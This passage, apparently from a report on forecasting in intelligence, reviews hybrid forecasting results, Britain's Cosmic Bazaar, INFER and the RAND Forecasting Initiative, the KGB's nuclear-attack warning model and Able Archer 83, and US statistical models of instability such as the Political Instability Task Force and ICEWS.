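The best hybrid system had a Brier score of 0.153, against 0.170 for the best method using the control group alone (both again half the published figures). IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* lists the result among the programme's accomplishments as a 10% gain in accuracy over the human-only baseline.

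The models accounted for only a little of the winning system's gain. The system used the control group's forecasts as well as those of its own people, so its crowd was about twice as large as that of the method it beat. Benjamin and colleagues found that applying their formula to the control group's forecasts produced 31% of the gain, adding their own people's forecasts brought the total to 97%, and adding the machine forecasts supplied the last 3%. The models also helped indirectly, since crowds who had seen a model's forecast scored about 6% better than crowds who hadn't, but none of these separate effects was statistically significant. Seeing the model's forecast helped skilled individuals but not the average forecaster, and people rarely used the controls for adjusting the model.

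On questions with suitable data, the best models beat the average person and did slightly worse than the best combination of people's forecasts. The models' worst failures came from bad data, including official series whose publishers had revised past values. The researchers had tried to cover as many questions as possible, and concluded that they should have covered fewer and checked the data more carefully.

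A better argument for using machine models came from a test in which researchers deleted forecasters at random to simulate having too few people for the number of questions. Accuracy fell as the number of forecasters shrank, but it fell less when the formula for combining forecasts included the models. Intelligence agencies are usually in that position, with far more questions than people to answer them.

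## Britain's Cosmic Bazaar and the American INFER platform

The British government opened an online prediction poll called Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020, the same year that funding ran out for the American agencies' internal prediction market. American officials announced a new platform in 2021, which became INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk). Cultivate Labs supplied the software for both Cosmic Bazaar and INFER.

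### Who runs Cosmic Bazaar and who takes part

A team in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, runs Cosmic Bazaar. The team is known by its director's title, Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). According to PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, the government set up the team in response to Lord Butler's 2004 review of intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. PHIA is part of the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes most of the assessments that the Joint Intelligence Committee, a group of senior officials, approves for ministers.

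The British site had an advantage over the American market because PHIA has a permanent duty to improve the methods of more than 1,700 analysts, so nobody had to find another office to take the site over. No office had a lasting duty to run the American market.

The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes the platform's users as civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies. They take part anonymously, so a junior data scientist can dispute an ambassador's forecast without worrying about rank. They may use only public information, and because the site is unclassified they can log in from home or abroad. Between 30 and 40 questions are open at a time, such as whether China will invade Taiwan by a given date. It isn't public who chooses the questions, but one aim is to cover distant or slow-moving problems that officials busy with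 covid-19 were missing.

The site ranks users by accuracy alone, and they follow their Brier scores closely. They can also vote for one another's comments and attend seminars by experts. The prizes are virtual badges and branded notebooks.

The Economist reported that by April 2021, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, but only about 200 took part regularly. Ciocca and colleagues put the total at 19,000 forecasts by November 2021, so the monthly pace had risen by about half. INFER (2023) gave the most recent participation figure, 2,000 forecasters, when it announced a joint project with the British team. The announcement still listed 41 departments, so part of it may repeat the older figures.

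The site seems to have been cheap. The Cabinet Office (2022) paid Cultivate Labs £150,050 to host an online platform and analyse its data for a year from April 2022. The contract notice doesn't name Cosmic Bazaar, but that is very probably the platform it describes. In August 2024, four years after the launch, the Cabinet Office advertised for a supplier of crowd forecasting software to combine numerical probabilities on "high priority questions related to analysis and assessment". The advertisement doesn't show whether officials bought the software, or whether the site is still running in late 2026.

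### Accuracy and influence

The British government has not published any accuracy results. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, by a former intelligence officer, confirms this and judges that it was probably too early to assess the site's impact. Charlie Edwards, who has been the director of PHIA, told The Economist that the top 20 or so competitors were "incredibly accurate", but this is a manager's opinion of his own team's project. Even if he is right, the best 20 of 1,300 people will include some who were lucky, and their scores don't show how well the crowd forecast did.

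When Ciocca and colleagues call the site's results "amazing", they are referring to the number of people using it. They reason that users from so many departments must think in different ways, which likely makes the forecasts more accurate. That is plausible, but the government could easily test it. Secrecy is a weak reason not to publish a score, because the site is unclassified and an average Brier score would not reveal a source or even a question.

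The one public example of the site's influence concerns Mozambique. In October 2020 the site asked about the country, and the answers suggested that the risk of jihadist activity was greater than officials had thought. This prompted others to look more closely, and the crowd proved right. Mozambique was not a priority that autumn, but such a site can cover low-priority countries because asking a question takes little effort. The Economist does not mention any decision that changed as a result, however, and one success picked out afterwards can't show how often the crowd raised false alarms. The magazine also reported that the site's insights were "trickling" into teams working on covid-19 and counter-terrorism.

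No published rule provides for using Cosmic Bazaar's forecasts in the Joint Intelligence Organisation's assessments. The organisation says its assessments draw on secret intelligence, open sources and experts in government, universities and business. It mentions crowd forecasting separately, as one of its innovative projects. Its drafters may well look at Cosmic Bazaar, since the people who run the site are their colleagues. But the assessments are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any have cited a crowd forecast.

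### Are the questions too harmless?

Some critics think platforms like this avoid the questions that matter. *bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* says one common explanation for the neglect of forecasting is that its questions are interesting but not obviously relevant to the specific, secret problems governments face. It adds that Downing Street set up a forecasting operation and then disbanded it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo written for the administration that took office in 2025, makes a similar complaint about IARPA's tournaments, saying that the organisers needed many questions quickly and chose ones that were easy to write and settle at the expense of relevance to policy.

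This criticism is only partly fair to Cosmic Bazaar, which has asked about an invasion of Taiwan, hardly a harmless subject. It applies better to the joint project with INFER. In 2023 the two platforms posted identical questions on biofuels, artificial intelligence and the future of the internet. Two governments can discuss these topics in public without offending anyone, and ministers probably did not need the answers urgently.

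The more serious limit is that officials can't ask about the government's own plans without revealing them. Suppose a minister is thinking of expelling another country's diplomats and wants to know how it would retaliate. Posting that question would reveal the plan to 2,000 people, some of whom work for other governments. Forecasters on an unclassified site can predict what others will do if Britain carries on as usual, but officials usually want to know what will happen if they change course.

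Precise questions are also often narrower than the ones officials care about. Philip Tetlock, who co-led the Good Judgment Project, calls this the "rigour-relevance trade-off". A minister might want to know whether China is becoming more aggressive, but nobody can score an answer to that. One response is to break the big question into a cluster of small ones, using the rule the CIA tried in 1967. Forecasters estimate how likely a specific event would be if China were becoming more aggressive, and how likely if it were not.

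Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that China is becoming more aggressive. Forecasters put the chance that it will seize a certain island this year at 10% if it is becoming more aggressive and 1% if it isn't. A seizure would multiply the odds of growing aggression by ten, raising its probability from 30% to 81%. A year without a seizure would lower it only to 28%. An organiser therefore needs many such events, including fairly common ones, or the cluster will provide almost no evidence in a normal year. The organiser can score the forecasts of island seizures but still can't score the conclusion about aggression.

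### INFER, from Georgetown to RAND

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used these clusters on a platform called Foretell to study technological competition between the United States and China. INFER grew out of Foretell. In September 2021 Morgan Muir, a deputy director of national intelligence, told a conference at Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, that the National Intelligence Council would launch a new forecasting capability in 2022. In a paper published by Perry World House, Ciocca and colleagues describe a plan for three platforms. A public one opened in February 2022, and two more were to follow that year for staff of the civilian agencies, the Pentagon and the intelligence community.

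The Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security at the University of Maryland, not the Council, ran the public platform with Cultivate Labs. The seed money came from Open Philanthropy, a large private charitable funder. Its grant notice, *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security*, records $7,993,780 over two years from September 2021.

INFER's planned government sites apparently never opened. In February 2024, about two years after the public launch, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) wrote that INFER had included a public site "with the goal of expanding to government classified sites in the future".

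INFER worked with officials. INFER's *Looking back* (2023) describes workshops at which government and outside experts broke a strategic issue into events that forecasters could track. Subjects included Iran's nuclear capability and influence over armed groups in the region. The staff then sent analysts periodic reports on the crowd's forecasts, for which a language model drafted summaries of the forecasters' reasons. INFER also paid 85 "Pro Forecasters" from 26 countries to improve the quality of the forecasts.

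Unlike the earlier American market, INFER systematically collected forecasters' reasons. By the time the platform closed, its users had written 183,752 explanations for 200,901 forecasts. If analysts neglected the old market mainly because it gave no reasons, finished intelligence should have cited INFER's forecasts more often than the old market's. No public count of citations is available to check this.

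In February 2024 the platform moved to RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, and became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The two-year grant would have run out a few months earlier. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had previously run IARPA and founded the Georgetown centre where Foretell began. The platform may have moved to RAND because he was sympathetic to it, though nothing public shows that he arranged the move.

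*RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) reports 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions that year. Most of the uses it describes were in RAND's own studies, such as one on Russian propaganda before the 2025 German elections. One unnamed government client received forecasts on trouble spots such as Syria and the South China Sea. In May 2025, RAND still said the initiative aimed to become the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). That October, the public forecasting site Metaculus announced a joint contest with RAND offering $10,000 in prizes.

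The programme has since ended. The RAND Forecasting Initiative is now a read-only archive, which does not include a reason or date for the closure. The programme had 3,433 participants, and 298 of its 409 published questions were scored.

The archive contains more than Cosmic Bazaar has published. Anyone can see how the crowd's forecast changed on each scored question and calculate its accuracy. But the rankings use a relative Brier score, which compares forecasters with one another, so they don't measure whether the crowd did better than intelligence analysts. In 2024, RAND researchers studying China's chipmaking equipment were comparing the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND's own analysts, which is closer to the test an agency would need.

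The joint project could have provided another comparison, between a mostly official crowd and a public one. INFER said afterwards that it had gained insight from comparing the two communities, but no side-by-side scores are public. The top forecasters on INFER's ranking for the project answered at most six questions each, far too few to separate skill from luck.

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money to where it does the most good, have put nearly $100 million into forecasting. It argues that this much money should have produced concrete gains by now. INFER's public record contains little evidence of such gains. Its reports on Iran may have helped someone without outsiders knowing, but if they were valuable, an agency would probably have paid to keep the platform open.

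### What the interviewees wanted

Ciocca and colleagues wrote in 2022, when INFER was new, and meant their advice for the officials who were planning its government versions. They drew on a working group and 25 interviews with current and former officials and others. Besides explicit percentages, they recommended:

- classified and unclassified platforms, possibly open to allies
- a home in a central office such as ODNI
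- a prediction poll instead of a market
- an explanation alongside each crowd forecast of who took part and why they thought as they did
- a place for probabilities and crowd forecasts in the official rules for analysis

Interviewees preferred polls to prediction markets, partly because markets can reward good timing more than good judgment and partly because polls are easier to explain. They wanted both a classified site, which can use sensitive material, and an open one, which brings in people who are good at forecasting but are not specialists. One interviewee complained that officials treat classified information as "gospel".

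Some members of the working group wanted to make analysts include the crowd's forecast in their reports. Interviewees thought this too rigid and preferred that analysts only have to explain themselves when they disagreed with the forecast. This is a sensible compromise, because American estimates already have a tradition of recording dissent. However, it would create work for analysts every time the crowd produced an odd forecast, and many of the interviewees read intelligence rather than write it.

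The two platforms followed different parts of this advice.

| | Cosmic Bazaar | INFER and its RAND successor |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Cabinet Office | University of Maryland, then RAND |
| Secrecy | Unclassified, mainly for officials | Public; no sign that the classified sites opened |
| Allied access | Officials from several allied countries | Anyone; forecasters from 85 countries in 2023 |
| Route into written assessments | No published rule, but the same organisation drafts them | Reports to analysts; no published rule |
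| Published scores | None | 298 questions |
| Latest known status | Cabinet Office sought a software supplier in August 2024 | Closed |

Britain put its forecasting platform in the right office, but the United States ultimately did not. Neither government is known to have taken the last step of writing crowd forecasts into its rules for analysis.

### A 74% chance of adoption

At the end of each interview, Ciocca and colleagues asked how likely the US government was to adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years. The average answer was 74%, but only 47% of interviewees gave 70% or more. The median was therefore below 70%, and some very confident interviewees pulled the average up. If those below 70% averaged 60%, the rest must have averaged about 90%.

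The interviewees were a sympathetic group. Eight of the 23 people on the published list held posts at Perry World House, which had supported the creation of a new platform. Open Philanthropy, which funded INFER, also supported the drafting of the paper. INFER was about to expand at the time, which made optimism easy.

The forecast also lacks the clear outcome and deadline that a forecasting question needs. The interviewers asked whether efforts to implement these methods "across the U.S. government will succeed", but the paper reports the answers as the chance that the government would adopt a platform. The strictest reading would require a regular service that many agencies used, while the loosest had already been met, since The Economist noted in April 2021 that some forecasting tournaments remained in the Pentagon. The deadline could be June 2027 or June 2032, which are five and ten years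 after the paper's publication.

The forecast has not yet failed, but 74% by December 2026 looks much too high on all but the loosest reading of the question. INFER has closed, and there is no sign of its government versions. The Federation of American Scientists urged the new administration to have ODNI "resume" its work on crowd forecasting, which implies that the work had stopped. It suggested the RAND Forecasting Initiative as one possible operator. In May 2026 Stebbins and colleagues, also at RAND, were still explaining to analysts how forecasting could fit with the methods they already use. If no platform is in regular use by the deadline, the 74% forecast will receive a Brier score of 0.55, more than twice the penalty for a forecast of 50%.

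## The Soviet computer model for warning of nuclear attack

The KGB, the Soviet security service, built a computer model to warn of nuclear attack. From about 1979, its results reportedly went once a month to the Politburo, the small committee that ruled the Soviet Union. By contrast, there is no sign that any of the American or British forecasting platforms sent regular forecasts to a head of government.

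The KGB built the model to warn of an American surprise nuclear attack. In 1981 it also began a worldwide effort, known by the Russian acronym RYaN ("nuclear missile attack"), to collect signs that such an attack was coming. Many accounts use the name RYaN, or VRYaN, for both. But the model measured the balance of power between two countries over years, while the collection effort looked for preparations that might take days.

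### A score out of 100

Most public information about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The Board, an independent panel appointed by the White House, read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews. The report was secret until 2015, and censors have blacked out many passages, including some that would identify its sources.

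Military and economic specialists developed the model in the mid-1970s. The National Interest article *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates its completion to 1979. The model's database had about 40,000 weighted items. The Board never saw them but understood that they reflected the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. The state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the program continually recalculated Soviet power as a percentage of American power.

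| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 100 | Combined economic, military and political power of the United States (fixed) |
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety for the Soviet Union |
| 60 | The Soviet Union is safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The Soviet score by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union is dangerously inferior |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. In a partly blacked-out passage, the Board reports a claim that the Soviet Union would then strike first within a few weeks. But the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on the score, and the model apparently was not linked to the military's operational plans.

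Some KGB officers had hoped that technological progress would raise the score, but it fell. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study by a CIA historian, reports that in early 1981 the KGB used a computer program several years old to produce an estimate, and concluded that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. This supports the Board's account that such a program existed. The thresholds and the score of 45 come only from the Board's report.

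Because the American total was always 100, the Soviet score could fall when American power grew, even if Soviet power had not changed. A one-third rise in American power, for example, would have cut a Soviet score of 60 to 45.

The weights mattered just as much. Suppose, with invented figures, that Soviet military power was 80% of America's and Soviet economic power was 30%. Weighting military power at 60% and economic power at 40% gives a score of 60, which means the country is safe. Changing the weights to 20% and 80% lowers the score to 40, which means it is in mortal danger. The facts are the same in both cases, so the conclusion depends on the designers' judgment about the weights.

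### Collecting the signs

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new Reagan administration was preparing for war and might strike first. He gave a special institute until November to tell KGB posts abroad what to look for, although its staff asked for more time. Some officers in the field thought the requirements were badly conceived because they had been rushed. By 1983 posts in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing.

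The KGB's catalogue eventually had 292 indicators. They included unusually full car parks at the White House, officials abruptly leaving dinners, blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock and museums evacuating their collections. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, contains East German copies of the KGB's papers with commentaries. Jones thinks the full catalogue makes the effort look more rational than earlier, shorter lists did. For example, the KGB had identified the aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war.

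Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later described a "vicious circle" in which Moscow required officers to report alarming information whether or not they believed it, became alarmed by their reports, and demanded more. According to the Board, none of the London officers working on RYaN thought an attack was near. Yet in March 1984 the London post sent a top-priority cable about a cruise missile exercise, using information from a British newspaper. Moscow praised another of its reports, on a local campaign for blood donors, as especially interesting. An analyst using Bayes' rule should have given such reports a likelihood ratio close to 1, because the officers would have sent them whether or not an attack was coming.

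The East German security ministry, the Stasi, kept its own version of the catalogue. Its foreign intelligence branch wrote in *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986) that it was covering 226 of the 292 indicators, "though to varying degree", and proposed new ones. Under these, almost any behaviour by Western intelligence services could count as a warning. They might be preparing for war if they stepped up their spying, if their agents abroad did less, or if they kept to their normal routine when other signs suggested they should be busier.

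With so many indicators, false alarms were inevitable. If each of the 226 had a 1% chance of appearing in a given month for innocent reasons, independently of the others, there would be a 90% chance that at least one would appear that month. Watchers needed to know which signs, and how many of them, indicated danger. Fischer, in his commentary for Schaefer and colleagues, found no ranking, weights or tipping point in the papers on the catalogue. The Stasi was still trying to pick out "key indicators" in 1986, five years after Andropov's speech.

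### Why nobody could check the model

No country had ever launched a surprise attack on a nuclear power's arsenal, so the KGB had no cases from which to estimate the model's weights. The model's designers used the Second World War instead. Industrial production helped decide that war, which lasted for years, but steel production would not have helped Soviet leaders during a nuclear attack, when they would have had, by the Board's estimate, about ten minutes to choose a response.

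The KGB also assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority. The closest test came from 1945 to 1949, when the United States alone had atomic bombs but did not attack the Soviet Union. The Americans had few bombs then, so the assumption could still have been right, but the KGB had no example to support it.

The score was also not a probability, so the model produced a machine forecast only in a loose sense, and nobody can calculate a Brier score for a value such as 45. The KGB could have estimated the probability of an attack at each level, but those estimates would have been almost impossible to check. Ten years of peace would barely have helped to distinguish a serious danger from a negligible one, because the chance of ten peaceful years is 60% if the annual chance of attack is 5%, and 99% if it is 0.1%.

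The KGB could still have tested the model's parts, for instance by having separate teams choose the weights and comparing the resulting scores. No public document shows that it did. According to a Wilson Center Digital Archive summary of talks in August 1984, the KGB was developing a warning system based on "objective" indicators that would be hard to manipulate. People would still have to judge whether a full car park was a sign of war, even if the count of cars was objective.

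### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. East-West relations were already very bad. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. The exercise used new procedures for nuclear orders and simulated a move from normal readiness to general alert. In their own exercises, Warsaw Pact forces always assumed a NATO surprise attack would begin under cover of a training manoeuvre.

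The Board thought the Soviet reaction was unprecedented in scale. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would deliver them. The Board concluded that at least some forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. But American intelligence had detected no large-scale mobilisation, and the Board found the depth of Soviet concern "difficult to gauge".

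Historians who think the danger was real usually cite Gordievsky's testimony along with these movements. He recalled that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its posts urgent telegrams reporting an alert at American bases and implying that the countdown to a first strike might have begun. Jones, a nuclear specialist at the National Security Archive, a Washington research group, has argued that the Soviets mistook the exercise for the prelude to an attack.

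In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) uses East German, Czechoslovak and some Soviet records to argue that this is wrong. Intelligence officers in the Soviet bloc knew the exercise's script in advance. An East German agent inside NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down, but its first two meetings after Able Archer dealt mainly with domestic matters. Former Soviet commanders and officials said they had never expected an attack, and nobody has found Gordievsky's telegram. Miles also says the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, exactly when the exercise turned to nuclear weapons, and commanders who feared an attack would have been unlikely to relax then.

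That last argument depends on a disputed date, since the Board put the end of the alert at 11 November. Miles's witnesses, most of whom spoke years later, also had reason to present themselves as level-headed. The KGB's archives remain closed, and allied files can't show everything Moscow feared. Even so, the case against a near-war is stronger. The alert shows that some commanders took precautions, but the evidence that leaders considered striking first is thin, and much of it traces back to Gordievsky. Fischer has become more cautious. In his 1997 study for the CIA, he judged it more accurate to see the war scare as genuine fear than as propaganda. He later wrote that the tone of the KGB's cables and Gordievsky's accounts had "mesmerized" him, and that the Soviets were nervous but not "shaking in their boots".

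A local alert could still have been dangerous if the Americans had responded with their own. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw the Soviet activity and advised against raising American readiness. The Board thought the officers in charge had acted correctly but on instinct, because nobody had told them that Soviet leaders might truly be afraid.

In May 1984 the American agencies wrote that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board thought the evidence could not support such certainty. It wanted estimates on such questions to give a few possible explanations, each with a rough probability and the harm that would result from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose the agencies thought it 80% likely that the war talk was propaganda and 20% likely that the fear was real, and that wrongly dismissing real fear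 would do ten times as much harm as wrongly dismissing the propaganda explanation. The expected harm is then 0.2 × 10 = 2 for dismissing the fear and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for dismissing the propaganda explanation, so a president should be careful even though the analysts are probably right.

### Did the leaders believe the model?

The scored model probably had little to do with those five days in November. It measured factors such as industry, population and weapons, which a short exercise would hardly have changed, and its score was still above 40 the following year. RYaN's reports from abroad were more likely to cause a sudden alarm, but that system was unfinished. The exercise began on 7 November 1983. In a Stasi record of that date, held in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, tells the East Germans that "no central or principled decisions"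 about the system had yet been made.

Miles takes this as evidence that RYaN was only a research project. His argument is convincing for the system of indicators, but the Politburo may already have been receiving scores from the older model, as the Board believed. East German officials would not necessarily have known about that.

Accounts of what the leaders made of the scores are largely guesswork. The Board suspected them of automation bias, trusting a computer because almost all of them had trained as engineers, but admitted that the model's influence on the Politburo was "not clear". Miles found plenty of scepticism about computers. A senior party official pointed out that American warning systems had mistaken flocks of geese for missiles. When a Soviet satellite system reported a mass American launch in September 1983, the officer on duty dismissed it as false, and the General Staff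 accepted his judgment at once.

Even Andropov's views are hard to determine. In July 1981, two months after warning his officers of a possible first strike, he told the head of the Stasi that the Americans were preparing for war but were "not willing to start a war". He thought they wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate without fighting, and added that he might be wrong.

### Adoption without evidence

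Unlike most of the American tools, the KGB's model had a permanent staff, data from across the government and a regular place in the leaders' reading. It got these without any evidence that it was accurate. The American agencies' prediction market lost its funding even though it had years of forecasts that anyone with access could score for accuracy.

Much of the difference between how leaders treated the Soviet model and the CIA's Bayesian reports came from the model's sponsor, Yuri Andropov. William Colby could order the CIA to try Bayesian reports, but he could not make a president use them. Andropov ran the KGB when it built the model, sat on the Politburo that received the results, and became Soviet leader in November 1982. The KGB had also told the Politburo that it could not assess the balance of power without such a model, which made the model hard to refuse.

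The model also fit the leaders' fears. Many of them had lived through Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 and already believed a warning system was worth having. The Politburo approved the model in the late 1970s, before it produced its worst scores, so its members did not approve it simply because its scores matched their views. But once the score fell, it matched what Andropov and others were already saying about American intentions, and there is no sign that any of them asked for proof.

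The Soviet decision to use an untested warning system can reasonably be defended only if a false alarm would do little harm. A government may prefer such a system to none when a missed warning could mean the end of the country, and the United States was spending billions on its own warning systems. But a false alarm that led the Soviet Union to strike first would have caused the war that the model was supposed to prevent.

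The KGB kept looking for signs of a surprise attack after the fear of one had faded. According to Schaefer and colleagues, it was still compiling monthly reports on these signs in April 1989, long after the superpowers had begun to scrap some of their missiles. Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, dismissed RYaN as regular reports that one country or another did not intend to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days. Those forecasts were all correct, but anyone who simply guessed that there would be no attack was also correct.

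## Statistical models of conflict in US intelligence and military commands

The KGB could not check its model's weights because no country had ever launched a surprise nuclear attack on another nuclear power. Civil wars and government collapses are also rare, but enough have happened since the 1950s to fit and test a model. In 1994 the CIA began paying a group of academics to do so. Vice President Al Gore had asked for the project, according to *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (King and Zeng, 2001). The group was first called the State Failure Task Force and later the Political Instability Task Force. Ciocca and colleagues listed it as still running in 2022.

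### Four variables

Goldstone, Bates and colleagues described the task force's main published model in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010). They defined instability as a civil war with at least 1,000 deaths, a sudden collapse of central authority or of democracy, or a genocide. They found 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003, which began in only 1.9% of country-years (one country observed for one year).

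Because outbreaks of instability were so rare, the researchers borrowed the case-control method that medical researchers use to study uncommon diseases. For each country that became unstable, they randomly picked three countries in the same region that had stayed stable, and compared all four using data from two years earlier. For instance, they compared an African country that became unstable in 1969 with three stable African countries, using 1967 data for all four.

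They tried a long list of variables and expected to need a complicated model. Four were enough.

| Risk factor | Compared with | Odds of instability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 37 |
| Armed conflict in four or more neighbouring states | Fewer than four | 22 |
| High infant mortality (75th percentile) | Low (25th percentile) | 6.6 |
| State-led discrimination against a minority | None | 1.9 |

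Factionalism here means winner-take-all politics between hostile blocs, as in Thailand before the 2006 coup. Other half-democratic or half-autocratic governments had about six times the odds of instability that full autocracies had, while full democracies had about the same odds as full autocracies. The multipliers are imprecise, and the one for neighbours in conflict could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 142.

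The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the data on factionalism partly record low-level violence, such as intimidation at elections, so the model might be using violence to predict violence. When Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of violence and protest to the model, the effect of factionalism did not shrink, which largely answers his objection.

The researchers turned risk scores into yes-or-no forecasts by choosing the cut-off at which the false-positive and false-negative rates were about equal. The model then correctly classified 80% of the countries that became unstable and 82% of those that didn't. A leading academic model of civil war, which used ten variables, correctly classified 71% of each group on nearly the same cases. Neural networks were not substantially more accurate than the simple equation.

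### Why most of the alarms are false

"Over 80% accuracy" sounds as though four warnings in five come true. When few countries collapse each year, nothing like that happens. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 country-years end in collapse, and that a model is right 80% of the time about countries that will collapse and 80% of the time about countries that won't. It flags 16 of the 20 collapses. It also flags a fifth of the 980 stable cases, which is 196. The chance that a flagged country collapses is

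(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.20) = 0.016 / 0.212 ≈ 7.5%.

More than nine in ten alarms are false. For half of them to be right, the model would have to wrongly flag fewer than 2% of stable countries instead of 20%.

The task force's own test gave almost the same result. Goldstone and colleagues imagined an analyst using their model for ten years from the end of 1994, re-estimating it each year from earlier data only. They counted the riskiest fifth of countries as predicted to become unstable.

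| | Became unstable | Stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest fifth | 18 | 233 |
| All others | 3 | 992 |

The model predicted 18 of 21 onsets, and 7% of its alarms were correct. It was right in 81% of all cases. A forecast that no country would ever break down would have been right in 98% of cases, but it would have been useless because it would have missed every onset.

The alarms were still useful, because a flagged country was about 24 times as likely to become unstable as one that was not flagged. Some of the false alarms were early, since the task force estimated that nearly half of the countries entering the riskiest tenth would become unstable within five years. The list had about 25 countries a year, two of which would become unstable. An agency can easily have an analyst look more closely at all of them, but a government that evacuated its embassy each time a country was flagged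 would soon stop using the list.

### How well the accuracy held up

King and Zeng carried out the first independent evaluation of the task force's early work. Harvard IQSS's *State Failure*, a post on their critique, says they found methodological errors in the task force's forecasts, which were based on case-control data. Such data exaggerate risk unless the analyst corrects for the sampling. The odds of instability are 1 to 3 in a sample with three stable countries for each unstable one, but about 1 to 52 in the world. The analyst therefore has to multiply the sample odds by 3/52, or about 0.058, before converting them to a probability. A country with even odds in the sample has a real risk of about 5%.

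Goldstone and colleagues applied a correction published by King and Zeng. The correction matters because 87% of the cases in the riskiest tenth became unstable in one of Goldstone's matched samples, compared with about 11% in the ten-year test on all countries.

A second weakness, which is harder to fix, is that the team chose the model's four variables using data that ran to 2003, even though the imaginary analyst of 1994 estimated the model using only old data. The data to 2003 already included 17 of the 21 onsets in the test. Of the four onsets the team added later, the model put three in the riskiest fifth. That is encouraging, but four cases are far too few to show how well the model forecasts.

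Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, tested the model on later years and found that it did relatively poorly. Its predictive power had peaked in 1995–2004, the decade used in the original test. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, were only part of the reason. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. A peak in that decade would also be expected if the variables had been chosen partly to fit it. Either way, an agency that adopted the model in 2010 because of the "over 80%" figure would have been relying on a result from the model's best years.

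### ICEWS: turning news into data

Infant mortality and type of government change slowly, so the task force's model, which relied on them, was little help in predicting which month a crisis would come. In February 2007 DARPA, the agency that had funded the Policy Analysis Market, asked industry for ideas for a faster system. Keller (2007), in *DARPA program to develop computer system to forecast wars*, reported that the system was meant to help military commanders anticipate crises and decide where to send resources. It became the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS).

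The project relied mainly on news stories. *Automated Production of High-Volume, Near-Real-Time Political Event Data* (Schrodt, 2010) describes how the team, led by Lockheed Martin, turned about 8 million stories into records of who had done what to whom. Software first split each story into sentences and discarded irrelevant material, which took considerable work. An earlier project on the Middle East had collected basketball reports because it searched for "Jordan" at the height of Michael Jordan's career. World Cup reports describe countries "battling" each other, and stories about anniversaries of the Second World War can look like reports of new fighting between America and Japan. In quiet places, sport made up as much as a third of the stories.

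The program then looked up the remaining words in two dictionaries, one of about 15,000 verb phrases and one of about 20,000 political actors. It coded 26 million sentences in six minutes. Repeated stories help with forecasting, because editors repeat what they think is important, but they distort comparisons over many years, because news agencies' habits and budgets change.

*Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2012) puts the accuracy of the automated coding at just over 70%, up from 50% for older programs. Human coders reach about 80% at best, but 8 million stories are too many for them to read.

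### What ICEWS forecast

The first version covered 29 countries in the area of the US Pacific Command, from Madagascar to Japan. Every month it gave the probability of each of five kinds of crisis up to three months ahead. Ward's team at Duke University, one of several on the project, combined the coded news with slower-changing data, such as elections, income and excluded ethnic groups. In the rebellion model, for example, hostile words between government and opposition raised the risk most where one or two ethnic groups were shut out of power, and hardly at all where none was.

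The table shows the Duke models' scores on data not used to fit them. The ranking score is the chance that a model gave a higher probability to a month with a crisis than to a month without one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Crisis | Ranking score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Rebellion | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Insurgency | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Ethnic violence | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Domestic political crisis | 0.96 | 0.06 |
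| International crisis | 0.98 | 0.03 |

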